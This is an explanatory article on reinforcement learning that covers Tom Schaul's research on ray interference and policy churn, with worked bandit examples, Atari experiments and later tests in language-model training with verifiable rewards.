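# Tom Schaul on ray interference and policy churn in reinforcement learning

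## Background: agents that change their own training data

Ray interference and policy churn are two effects in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, showed that an agent can learn the parts of a task one at a time, with long stretches of almost no progress in between, even where learning them all at once would be faster. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in typical runs on Atari video games, a single update changed the agent's preferred action in about a tenth of all states.

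Tom Schaul is the first author of both papers. Diana Borsa, Joseph Modayil and Razvan Pascanu co-wrote the paper on ray interference. André Barreto, John Quan and Georg Ostrovski co-wrote the one on policy churn, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. All seven worked at DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. Schaul's personal home page lists the post of senior staff research scientist at DeepMind London and research interests in reinforcement learning, neural networks and optimisation with little manual tuning.

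### States, actions and values

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In a video game, the state is roughly what is on the screen, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is the change in score. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may specify a single action or give each action a probability.

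The aim of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Rewards can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned them, so the usual quantity to maximise is the discounted return,

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy from then on. An agent that has estimates of these values can act on them directly: the greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

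Suppose an agent faces two states, A and B, and can go left or right in each. It keeps a table of estimates of each action's value in each state. Left has a slightly higher estimate than right in both states, so the greedy policy always goes left. In A, the estimates are 1.00 for left and 0.95 for right. Now the agent goes left in A, the episode ends, and the reward is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the update moves the estimate for left a tenth of the way from 1.00 to 0, which gives 0.90. The estimate for right is still 0.95, so right is now the greedy action in A.

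| | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | left in A, left in B |
| After, with a table | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | right in A, left in B |
| After, with a shared term | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 | right in A, right in B |

In the last row, the states share a parameter. The estimate for going left is now the sum of an entry specific to the state and a term $b$ that is common to both states and starts at 0. The same experience in A lowers both A's entry and $b$ by 0.1. The estimate for left therefore falls by 0.2 in A and by 0.1 in B, which is enough to switch the greedy action in B as well, even though the agent was never there.

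Real agents share far more than one term. A table can't hold a separate entry for every possible screen of a video game, so agents use a function approximator instead. This is a model with shared parameters, nowadays nearly always a neural network. Sharing lets an agent apply what it learned on one screen to a similar one, but it also means that a change for one state affects others, whether or not that is wanted. One agent in the churn experiments by Schaul and colleagues had a network of 1.7 million parameters, and each update could affect the values of all actions in all states.

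These networks learn by gradient updates. The training program takes some data, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce an error (or raise the expected reward), and moves each one a small step in that direction. A training run consists of millions of these steps, and each one produces a slightly different policy.

### Where the data come from

On-policy reinforcement learning uses data from the agent's current policy, while off-policy learning uses data from another policy, such as an older version of that policy or a deliberately more random one.

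REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy gradient methods, is on-policy. These methods adjust the action probabilities directly, without going through a table or network of values. In a task where each episode is a single choice, the agent draws an action from its policy $\pi$, and the update makes that action more likely in proportion to the reward $r$ that followed:

$$\Delta\theta \propto r \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)$$

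Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. An action that the current policy almost never picks will almost never enter this calculation, however good it is. More generally, Schaul and colleagues write in the ray interference paper that "an incompetent agent will not generate much relevant training data."

Q-learning takes the other route and estimates action values. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, it forms a target

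$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. The target is bootstrapped, meaning that it rests partly on the agent's own estimate for the next state; the full return is not yet known. Q-learning is off-policy, because it learns about the greedy policy while a different one generates the data. Usually that is an epsilon-greedy policy, which takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise. The random actions are there for exploration, so that the agent sometimes tries what it currently rates as second best.

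Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined Q-learning with a neural network and called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN. They tested it on the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, and became the standard benchmark for this kind of agent. The network's only input was the pixels of the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 and converted to greyscale, and it produced one value for each of the 4 to 18 possible actions. With the same settings for all seven games, it beat earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

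Two additions stabilize DQN, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The first is the replay buffer, a memory of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). Each update uses a minibatch, a small random sample from this memory, typically of 32 transitions. Random sampling makes a minibatch less likely to consist of similar consecutive frames, and it mixes data from many past versions of the policy. The second is the target network, which *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as a separate set of parameters from an earlier point in training. The agent computes its targets from this copy and periodically overwrites it with the current parameters. The DQN variant in the churn paper overwrote the copy every 120,000 frames and made one update per 16 frames, so the copy stayed fixed for 7,500 updates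 at a time.

Schaul had worked on the replay buffer before either of the two later papers. DQN originally drew its minibatches uniformly, which treats a dull transition and a revealing one alike. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead drew transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^\alpha}{\sum_k p_k^\alpha}$$

where the priority $p_i$ grows with the gap between the target and the current estimate. This gap is the temporal-difference error, a rough measure of how surprising the transition is. Setting $\alpha = 0$ brings back uniform sampling. DQN with prioritised replay outperformed the uniform version on 41 of 49 Atari games.

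Prioritising some transitions distorts the mix of data, so the estimates drift towards a different answer. Schaul and colleagues corrected for this by giving over-sampled transitions less weight, but they applied the full correction only at the end of training. They argued that a small bias hardly matters before then, because the process is "highly non-stationary anyway".

### Sources of non-stationarity

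Non-stationarity means that the data or targets an agent learns from change during training. Training a network to sort labelled photographs does not normally involve it, because the photographs and labels are fixed before training begins, whereas in reinforcement learning the data and targets are not.

Changes in an agent's policy change the data it trains on. Mnih and colleagues gave the example of an agent whose greedy action is to move left, so that most of its training data come from the left-hand side of the screen. If an update makes right the greedy action, most of the data will come from the right-hand side. They warned that such feedback loops could leave the parameters stuck in a poor solution or make them diverge, and offered replay as a way to average over past behaviour. The data also change as the agent improves. An untrained agent acts at random and sees only states close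 to the start, and it sees the later parts of a game only once it is good enough to reach them.

Which data is useful also changes during training. In *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) compared exploration settings on 15 Atari games, including the amount of randomness and the tendency to repeat the last action. They found that picking the setting that looked best after the first 10% of training and keeping it to the end worked for some games, but lost a substantial part of the achievable score in many others. A setting that is good early may therefore not be good later.

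Their remedy was to vary the agent's settings during training. Before each episode, a simple selection rule called a multi-armed bandit chose a setting, favouring those that had recently done better than average. This performed about as well as one of the best fixed settings, without separate tuning for each game. Ideally the rule would have favoured settings by learning progress, which Schaul and colleagues defined as the improvement in the policy's expected return after learning from the resulting data. That is hard to measure during training, so they used the episode's score instead, although a high score is better evidence that the agent played well than that it learned much.

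*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why the targets shift too. A value estimate predicts how well a particular policy will do, so when the policy changes, the true value changes with it. Even if the policy were frozen, bootstrapped targets would keep moving, because every target contains an estimate that is still being learned. A target network only makes this drift happen in jumps.

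Both kinds of shift can occur in an environment that never changes, such as an Atari game with fixed rules. Igl and colleagues started from this observation, and it matters here because ray interference and policy churn also require no change in the environment.

The environment can also change. Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues wrote *The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning* (2018) after a week-long workshop. It sets out a research agenda for agents that live a single uninterrupted life, during which both the workings of the environment and the rewards may change. The agent may be unable to tell whether a change is permanent or temporary, and with limited memory it has to weigh learning something new against overwriting something old, a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. A footnote adds that a vast world can look non-stationary to an agent with limited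 resources even when it is constant, which makes it harder to separate changes in the world from changes in the agent. Researchers still refer to the list, recently in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026).

### Lasting effects of a temporary change

Igl and colleagues found evidence that some of the trouble remains after the policy settles down and the data stop shifting. They first tested this on image classification, where they could control the non-stationarity precisely, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Training lasted 2,500 passes through the data, and they altered the data during the first 1,000. In one version, the network began with a small fraction of the images and received more after each pass. In another, it began with wrong labels, which the researchers gradually corrected. In a third, they also redrew the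 remaining wrong labels at random on every pass. In all three, the last 1,500 passes used the complete and correct data.

Final accuracy on the training images was almost the same as it would have been without the tampering, but accuracy on unseen test images was significantly lower, even after the long final phase. Igl and colleagues suggested that a network tends to reuse features it already has if they are good enough, even when better ones exist. A follow-up experiment fits this explanation. Early features that were nearly useless for the final task, supporting only about 30% accuracy, did little damage to the end result, while middling ones, at around 60%, led to a marked drop.

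For reinforcement learning, they proposed a remedy called Iterated Relearning (ITER). Periodically, a freshly initialised network learns to reproduce the current agent's outputs, then replaces that agent, and training continues. The new network behaves like the old one but has not gone through all of its history. On six games from ProcGen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, ITER raised the average score on levels the agent had not seen before. In one game, *Climber*, it did so without raising the score on the training levels, as one would expect if the old network's internal features were the problem.

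The ProcGen result is less direct evidence than the image experiments, because some of ITER's benefit may have nothing to do with non-stationarity. Earlier work cited by Igl and colleagues found that copying a network into a fresh one of the same design can improve test accuracy even when the data never changed.

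## How ray interference produces learning plateaus

Schaul and colleagues attribute some plateaus in reinforcement learning to interference combined with coupling. A plateau is a stretch of training in which performance almost stops improving and later speeds up again. Their explanation applies when an agent's total performance is a sum of objective components, $J = J_1 + J_2 + \dots$, such as its scores in the different rooms of a game. Components interfere when an update that improves one makes another worse, meaning the cosine between their gradients is negative. Coupling means that the speed of learning depends on current performance, because the agent generates its own data. When both are present, a component with a small head start can improve quickly while the others stall or get worse. The agent then has to learn the others later, from a lower level.

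Ray interference is named after a diagram with two components, one on each axis. The arrows showing how performance changes form a pattern that resembles a ray, the flat fish.

### Two contexts and two actions

Schaul and colleagues analyzed the effect in a contextual bandit, a task in which each episode is a single choice. The agent sees context 1 or context 2 and goes left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for going left in context 1 or right in context 2, and nothing otherwise. $J_1$ is therefore the probability of going left in context 1, and $J_2$ the probability of going right in context 2. A perfect policy has $J_1 = J_2 = 1$.

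The policy has one weight for each context, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a bias $b$ that both contexts share:

$$J_1 = \sigma(w_1 + b), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(w_2 - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Raising $b$ makes left more likely everywhere, which is good in context 1 and bad in context 2. With $u = J_1(1-J_1)$ and $v = J_2(1-J_2)$, the gradients with respect to $(w_1, w_2, b)$ are

$$\nabla J_1 = u\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = v\,(0, 1, -1)$$

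and the cosine between them is $-1/2$, whatever the values of $J_1$ and $J_2$.

REINFORCE, the on-policy method described earlier, on average moves the parameters along $\nabla J_1 + \nabla J_2$. Multiplying this direction by each component's own gradient gives the speed at which that component changes:

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2u^2 - uv, \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2v^2 - uv$$

Here $t$ is the number of updates times the step size, so one unit of time is ten updates at a step size of 0.1. The squared term is what a component gains from its own data, and $uv$ is what it loses through the shared bias. The squared term reflects the coupling, because when the agent hardly ever goes left in context 1, both $u$ and the gain are tiny.

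Take an agent that starts with $J_1 = 0.05$ and $J_2 = 0.20$. It is bad at both, but $u$ is 0.0475 and $v$ is 0.16, so $J_1$ changes at a rate of about −0.003 and $J_2$ at +0.044. The weaker component gets worse. Following the two equations forward from there gives these approximate values:

| Time | $J_1$ | $J_2$ | Rate of $J_1$ | Rate of $J_2$ | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.003 | +0.044 | 0.041 |
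| 4 | 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.006 | +0.117 | 0.112 |
| 81 | 0.009 | 0.991 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 159 | 0.50 | 0.97 | +0.117 | −0.006 | 0.112 |

The agent has nearly mastered context 2 by time 11, when $J_2$ reaches 0.9. It then barely improves for well over a hundred units of time, until it learns context 1 and $J_2$ drops a little in turn. A graph of total performance therefore has a step, a long plateau and another step.

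### Winner-take-all regions and saddle points

$J_1$ falls whenever $2u < v$, and $J_2$ falls whenever $2v < u$. These conditions define two winner-take-all regions, in which one component improves while the other gets worse. Near the origin, where the agent is bad at both tasks, $u$ is almost equal to $J_1$ and $v$ to $J_2$, so a component gets worse when the other is more than about twice as large. If the starting points are spread evenly over all angles from the origin, about 59% of them fall in one of these regions.

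A path that enters such a region heads towards a corner of the diagram, either $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, where the agent does one task perfectly and never gets the other right. Both corners are saddle points, which the flow approaches from one direction and leaves in another. On the edge where $J_1 = 0$, $u$ is zero, so $J_1$ stays at zero and $J_2$ grows at rate $2v^2$ towards $(0,1)$. On the edge where $J_2 = 1$, $v$ is zero and $J_1$ grows at rate $2u^2$, away from $(0,1)$ towards the perfect policy at $(1,1)$. The same holds for $(1,0)$ with the two tasks swapped.

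An agent never lands exactly on a corner, but passing close to one takes a long time. Every term in the equations is a product of two quantities that vanish at the corner, so the usual linear approximation to the flow is zero there. Along the edge $J_2 = 1$, a small $J_1$ grows at a rate of roughly $2J_1^2$. $J_1$ takes about 54 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.5, and about 506 to grow from 0.001 to 0.5.

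The slowest point of a plateau lies on the line $J_1 + J_2 = 1$, where $u$ and $v$ are equal and total progress is $2u^2$. Total progress is 0.125 at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and about 0.0002 at $(0.01, 0.99)$. Paths that cross the line with $J_1$ between about 0.37 and 0.63 have no plateau. On all other paths, the plateau is flatter the closer the crossing point is to a corner.

Schaul and colleagues measured how often this happens. In simulated on-policy runs that began at low performance, 20% crossed a plateau where progress was $10^{-5}$ or less. Even where progress falls only to about $10^{-4}$, learning takes roughly ten times as long as on a balanced path that improves both components together. When the equations were followed without sampling noise, half of the paths that started from a total performance of 0.2 (out of 2) met a plateau where progress was about $10^{-4}$ or less.

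More components produce more plateaus. An agent with eight components learned them one after another, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer. Schaul and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, performance on the unlearned components declines throughout the earlier stages, so by the time the agent starts learning the last one, its performance on that component is far below its initial level. Second, the last component has to compete with everything the agent already knows. An update that helps the new component may harm the old ones, and the next updates then repair the damage, so the only lasting gains are in directions that don't affect the old components.

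Deeper or wider networks did not qualitatively change the results. Adding only useless actions, which are wrong in every context, made the problem easier for a given initial performance, because all components benefit when the agent learns to avoid them.

### Taking away interference or coupling

If each context has its own parameters, in a table or in separate networks, there is no shared bias and the gradients are at right angles. The equations simplify to $dJ_1/dt = u^2$ and $dJ_2/dt = v^2$, so neither component can decrease. From the same start of 0.05 and 0.20, $J_1$ reaches 0.80 after about 31 units of time, compared with about 163 with the shared bias. Total progress never drops below about 0.03 along the way. Coupling still makes learning slow from a very low start, but nothing pushes a component down to that level.

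Supervised learning removes coupling but leaves interference. The training program supplies the right action in each context, and the updates raise the logarithm of that action's probability. The cosine is still $-1/2$, but $J_1$ now changes at rate $u(1 - 2J_1 + J_2)$. At the same starting point, both components improve, at rates of about 0.052 and 0.104. Only the stronger component can still get worse temporarily, which happens to $J_1$ when it exceeds $(1+J_2)/2$ and to $J_2$ when it exceeds $(1+J_1)/2$. Progress on this objective can slow down but never speeds up again, so there is no plateau.

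Schaul and colleagues cover both cases, and many others, with one general form:

$$\nabla J_k = f_k(J_k)\, v_k$$

The vector $v_k$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to improve component $k$, and the number $f_k$ is the strength of the learning signal at the current level of performance. In the bandit, $f(J) = J(1-J)$ for on-policy learning. For supervised learning, whose updates follow the gradient of $\log J_k$, the factor is $1-J$. Both factors are zero at $J = 1$, where nothing remains to learn, but at $J = 0$ the supervised signal is at its strongest while the on-policy signal is zero. The same saddle points appear as long as $f(0) = 0$ and the directions conflict, although the general derivation assumes that the directions $v_k$ hardly change near those points.

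This is also why a little random behaviour helps so much. If 10% of the data come from random choices between the two actions, the agent takes the right one at least 5% of the time, however bad its policy. With the plain REINFORCE update, the factor becomes $(0.9J + 0.05)(1-J)$, which is 0.05 at $J = 0$. At $J = 0.01$, the signal is about six times as strong as with on-policy data, and the advantage grows as $J$ gets smaller. With entirely random behaviour, the data no longer depend on the policy. Off-policy learning is better known for causing problems, and its benefit here surprised some of the authors.

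Separate parameters do not fully protect against plateaus when there are three or more actions. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, studied a bandit with a single context, no shared parameters, and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, an ordinary policy gradient took over 7,000 iterations to escape from a wrong action. An action gains when its reward is above the policy's current average. When a third, worse action pulls this average down, the second-best action can also gain, and it gains faster than the best one because the agent picks it more often.

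Mei and Osband's remedy gives little weight to updates from actions that are both rare and worse than average. They proved that it escapes such corners quickly in tabular problems, but they also built an example with shared parameters where it fails. In that example, one parameter sets the probability of an action in two states, and the action's reward is 10 in one state and −100 in the other. Ordinary policy gradient correctly learns never to take the action. The limiting version of the new method, which ignores worse-than-average actions altogether, learns to take it one time in eleven. In a digit-recognition task with a shared network, the new method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

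### Stepwise learning in supervised networks

Plateaus of a similar shape also occur in supervised learning, on fixed data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear units between them. The relation between inputs and outputs splits into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength $s$. The network learns the strongest mode first, then the next, with a plateau in between. For two layers of weights and small, balanced starting values, the network's grasp $m$ of a mode follows

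$$\tau \frac{dm}{dt} = 2m(s - m)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the step size. The time to learn a mode is therefore roughly proportional to $1/s$.

Schaul and colleagues compare each mode to an objective component and note that the general equations in the two papers have a similar structure. They tentatively suggest that this is because the second layer receives its input from the first, which is still changing, so the second layer's training data also shift depending on what the network has already learned. They concede two differences. Low performance does not slow learning in a linear network the way it does for an on-policy agent. It is also unclear whether learning one mode undoes progress on another, because the larger mode may only drown out the signal from the smaller.

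The equation from Saxe and colleagues only partly supports the first difference. A mode near zero does grow slowly, but its growth is proportional to $m$, while in the bandit it is proportional to $J_1^2$. For a mode with $s = 1$, starting from 0.001 instead of 0.01 raises the time to reach 0.5 by half, from about 2.3 to 3.5 units of $\tau$. In the bandit, the same change multiplied the time by nine. On the second difference, Saxe and colleagues did find competition between modes in general, but their exact solution shows that learning in steps does not require interference. It applies to starting weights at which the modes don't interact, and the network still learns them one at a time because their strengths differ.

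More recent theory finds both kinds of growth in supervised learning. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, describe training as moving from one saddle point to the next, with the network using one or a few more of its units each time. In a simplified form of attention, the mechanism at the core of language models, the units follow a rich-get-richer rule whose simplest version is $dx/dt = x^2$, which is also the growth law near the bandit's corners, apart from a constant. In their simulations, larger initial weights shortened the plateaus. Zhang and colleagues cite ray interference as the reinforcement learning case of stepwise learning, but their theory does not cover it. According to Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, proving that this pattern holds throughout the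 training of deep networks is still an open problem, even for supervised learning.

Saxe and colleagues propose choosing initial weights that suit the data. This remedy does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because the agent has no dataset before it starts.

### From bandits to full-scale agents

All of the 2019 paper's ray interference experiments use bandits. Schaul and colleagues argue that larger tasks often have components too, such as the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and that coupling should be stronger there because an agent visits some parts of a game far more than others. They conjecture that plateaus on Atari games come from interfering skills, which in *Ms. Pac-Man* might be eating pellets, avoiding ghosts and eating ghosts. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) later tested whether interference within a game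 holds back learning. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reported ray interference between easy and hard problems in language-model training.

The 2019 paper also states that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning, even in complex domains. Skills may help each other more than they conflict, or common techniques adopted for stability may also relieve the problem. The agent may also learn one component after another without a visible pause, so a smooth learning curve doesn't rule out sequential learning.

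If the components are known, ray interference is easy to detect because some components stall while others improve, and the stalled ones improve later. Training a separate network for each component on the same fixed data confirms the diagnosis. If only the total score is available, the first sign is a plateau in an individual run's learning curve, which averaging over many runs tends to hide. Schaul and colleagues suggest two control experiments for this case. One changes the size or structure of the network to reduce interference, and the other fixes the data or makes learning more off-policy to reduce coupling. If the plateaus fade, ray interference was the likely cause.

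The controls matter because reinforcement learning can proceed in steps for other reasons. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then took a fixed route to that corner that passed through the cheese where possible, and later went straight to the cheese. With each change, regret (the shortfall from the best possible return) dropped sharply and a measure of the policy's complexity rose. Elliott and colleagues attribute these steps to a shifting trade-off between performance and simplicity. You could not tell from a learning curve alone whether this trade-off or ray interference was the cause.

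Some common training methods may make ray interference worse. A curriculum that gives an agent more practice on tasks where it has recently improved favours the tasks it is already learning fastest. Bootstrapping may do the same, because values improve faster in states whose neighbours already have accurate estimates. In methods that train a population of agents and keep the best, the fastest early learner can replace slower ones before they have mastered anything else.

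Most of the remedies that Schaul and colleagues list weaken either coupling or interference. They suggest reducing coupling with exploratory data or data from other agents, a form of prioritised replay that rebalances the data, and extra rewards for intermediate steps. To reduce interference, they suggest networks with separate modules or outputs for different components, and methods that alter conflicting gradients directly. If the components are explicit, a separate network can learn each one, and a single network can then learn to imitate them all. Schaul and colleagues tested none of these as a full solution.

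*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) describes a later method that alters gradients. If the cosine between two tasks' gradients is negative, gradient surgery removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. In the bandit above, this cancels the $uv$ term and leaves $dJ_1/dt = 1.5u^2$. At the starting point of 0.05 and 0.20, $J_1$ then rises at a rate of about 0.003 instead of falling at about the same rate. The rise is still slow at first because the agent collects almost no useful data in context 1.

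## Tests of ray interference in Atari games and language models

In 2020, Fedus and colleagues at Google Brain tested the conjecture that the parts of *Montezuma's Revenge* interfere with each other. Their agent was a version of Rainbow, a successor to DQN, with an extra reward for exploration because points are rare in this game. It quickly reached a score of 6,600 and then stopped improving.

The researchers copied the stalled agent and started every episode of the copy at the position where the original had stopped. The two networks learned separately, so nothing the copy learned about later rooms could damage the original's play in earlier ones. The copy reliably passed the plateau and reached up to 14,500 points. An agent with fresh random weights also got past 6,600 from the same position, but the original did not, even with longer training or a network of twice the capacity. The original's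 replay buffer already held experience from beyond the plateau, so too little exploration doesn't explain its failure to progress.

Fedus and colleagues then repeated the experiment across the Atari games, starting each copy at the point of highest score in a stored episode. The Rainbow copies improved on the original in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. For plain DQN the median gain was 17%. Training the original Rainbow agent for twice as long gained only 3.3%. Doubling its network's capacity gained 7.4% according to the main text, although an appendix caption reports no median improvement.

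### Prediction errors in different parts of a game

Fedus and colleagues measured interference more directly in a second experiment. They divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment and recorded how its temporal-difference errors changed in the others. In *Pong*, training on any segment generally reduced the errors everywhere. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in the other four. *Breakout* also showed interference, although it has no rooms or obvious stages. There, training on later segments interfered more with earlier ones than the reverse.

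These measurements are good evidence of interference, but they don't test for coupling, because the researchers kept the target network fixed while taking them, which made the task supervised learning for that period. Larger prediction errors also don't necessarily mean worse play.

The copying experiment is harder to interpret because it changes several things at once. The copy has its own parameters, but it also trains only on later states and never has to play the opening. When the copies started from a variety of high-scoring positions, the median gain fell to 11.9%, although more games improved. Fedus and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the harder task of handling more situations.

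The replay data showed some sign of coupling. Early in training, the agent learned almost exclusively from the first segment of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and later the mix of data shifted back and forth between segments. Fedus and colleagues suggested that replay failed to prevent forgetting because of feedback between learning and data generation, but they did not test this.

### Learning from checkable answers

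Researchers have since looked for the same effect in language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy is a language model that trains on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. For each complete attempt, called a rollout, the model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The probability of solving each problem can then be treated as one component of the objective.

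The usual measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 measures average accuracy, while pass@k with a large $k$ shows how many problems the model can solve at all. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% for every $k$. A model that solves each problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%.

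A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of $n$ rollouts, and each one gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every rollout fails, every reward is 0, and so are the average and every advantage, so the problem contributes nothing to the gradient. This is the counterpart of $f(0)=0$ in the bandit. Some versions also divide by the spread of rewards in the group, which gives rare successes more weight but leaves the advantages at 0 in a group with no successes.

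With eight rollouts per group, a problem that the model solves 30% of the time gives a usable signal in about 94% of groups, while a problem that it solves one time in a thousand gives one in only 0.8%. Such hard problems are common. When Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on a large set of mathematics problems, it failed all 32 attempts on more than half of them.

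### Higher accuracy on fewer problems

For *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), Nguyen, La and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math, in versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on four benchmarks, including problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Average accuracy rose steadily during training, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling.

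Nguyen and colleagues measured interference by having the base model write four answers to each training problem, then tracking how each training update changed the log-probability of the correct ones. The changes became increasingly negative, so learning from one batch was making known correct solutions to other problems less likely. When the researchers compared pairs of checkpoints on the test problems, larger falls in these probabilities went with larger falls in pass@128. This comparison matters because the falls in probability could be harmless by themselves, since a model may have switched to a different correct solution.

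The problems that improved were mostly those where the base model already gave correct solutions a high probability. Accuracy tended to fall where that probability was low. For example, the Qwen models answered either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and the models gradually stopped writing code. But code had been more accurate on the Minerva test benchmark, and performance dropped on the problems the models used to solve with it.

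This resembles the winner-take-all stage of ray interference. The later stage, in which the neglected components catch up, did not appear in these runs.

As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues proposed SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong. It also adds a penalty for forgetting the base model's answers. They tested three models on four benchmarks. At large $k$, GRPO scored below the base model in 10 of the 12 cases, and SELF scored above it in 9. SELF's average accuracy was close to GRPO's. Since SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

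Choosing harder problems can also hurt performance. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training only on the hardest problems lowered average scores by between 1 and 11 points, depending on the model. Training on problems that the model sometimes solved gave slightly better results than training on the full set.

### Mixing easy problems with hard ones

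Qu and colleagues tested whether training on easy problems helps a model solve hard ones. They collected 256 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts, and 256 easy ones that it solved about 30% of the time. When the model trained on both sets, its performance on the hard problems rose faster at first, but plateaued earlier and at a lower level than when it trained on the hard problems alone.

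They also tried giving the model the start of a written solution. For each hard problem, they looked for the shortest opening passage, or prefix, from which the base model could reach the right answer at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of hard problems with and without prefixes. The scores below are for the hard problems, tested without prefixes.

| Training problems | Pass@1, no prefixes in training | Pass@16, no prefixes in training | Pass@1, prefixes in training | Pass@16, prefixes in training |
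|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Prefixes raised every score and removed most of the damage from the easy problems. The easy problems still helped on AIME 2025, where adding about 1,000 of them without prefixes raised pass@1 from 49.6% to 61.9%.

Part of the damage may come from the hard problems' smaller share of each batch rather than from interference. If the batch size stays the same, adding 1,000 easy problems leaves only about a fifth of each batch for the hard ones. In a smaller experiment, Qu and colleagues paired one hard problem with one easy problem. They compared two easy problems of similar difficulty, one whose text was closely related to the hard problem and one whose text was not. The unrelated problem slowed learning on the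 hard one much more, although both took up the same share of the data.

It is unclear whether adding the related problem helped or hurt compared with training on the hard problem alone. Qu and colleagues write in the text that it "slightly accelerates training", but in the figure caption they write that training with it took many more steps than training on the hard problem alone, and that only the prefixes made learning faster. They also describe slow progress with a related problem in the introduction, which fits the caption better.

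Prefixes mainly weaken coupling by lifting the success rate above zero, so the model starts to get a learning signal from its own rollouts. They also give away part of the solution, so weaker coupling doesn't explain the whole gain. The method depends on the model applying what it learns with prefixes to the same problems without them. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to the prefix, it did better on problems with prefixes and worse on those without.

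### Training across several domains

Interference is much weaker in some mixtures. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use together. The mixed model beat the specialist for the relevant domain on six of nine benchmarks. It was trained for 1,000 steps across all five domains, while each specialist was trained for 400 steps on one.

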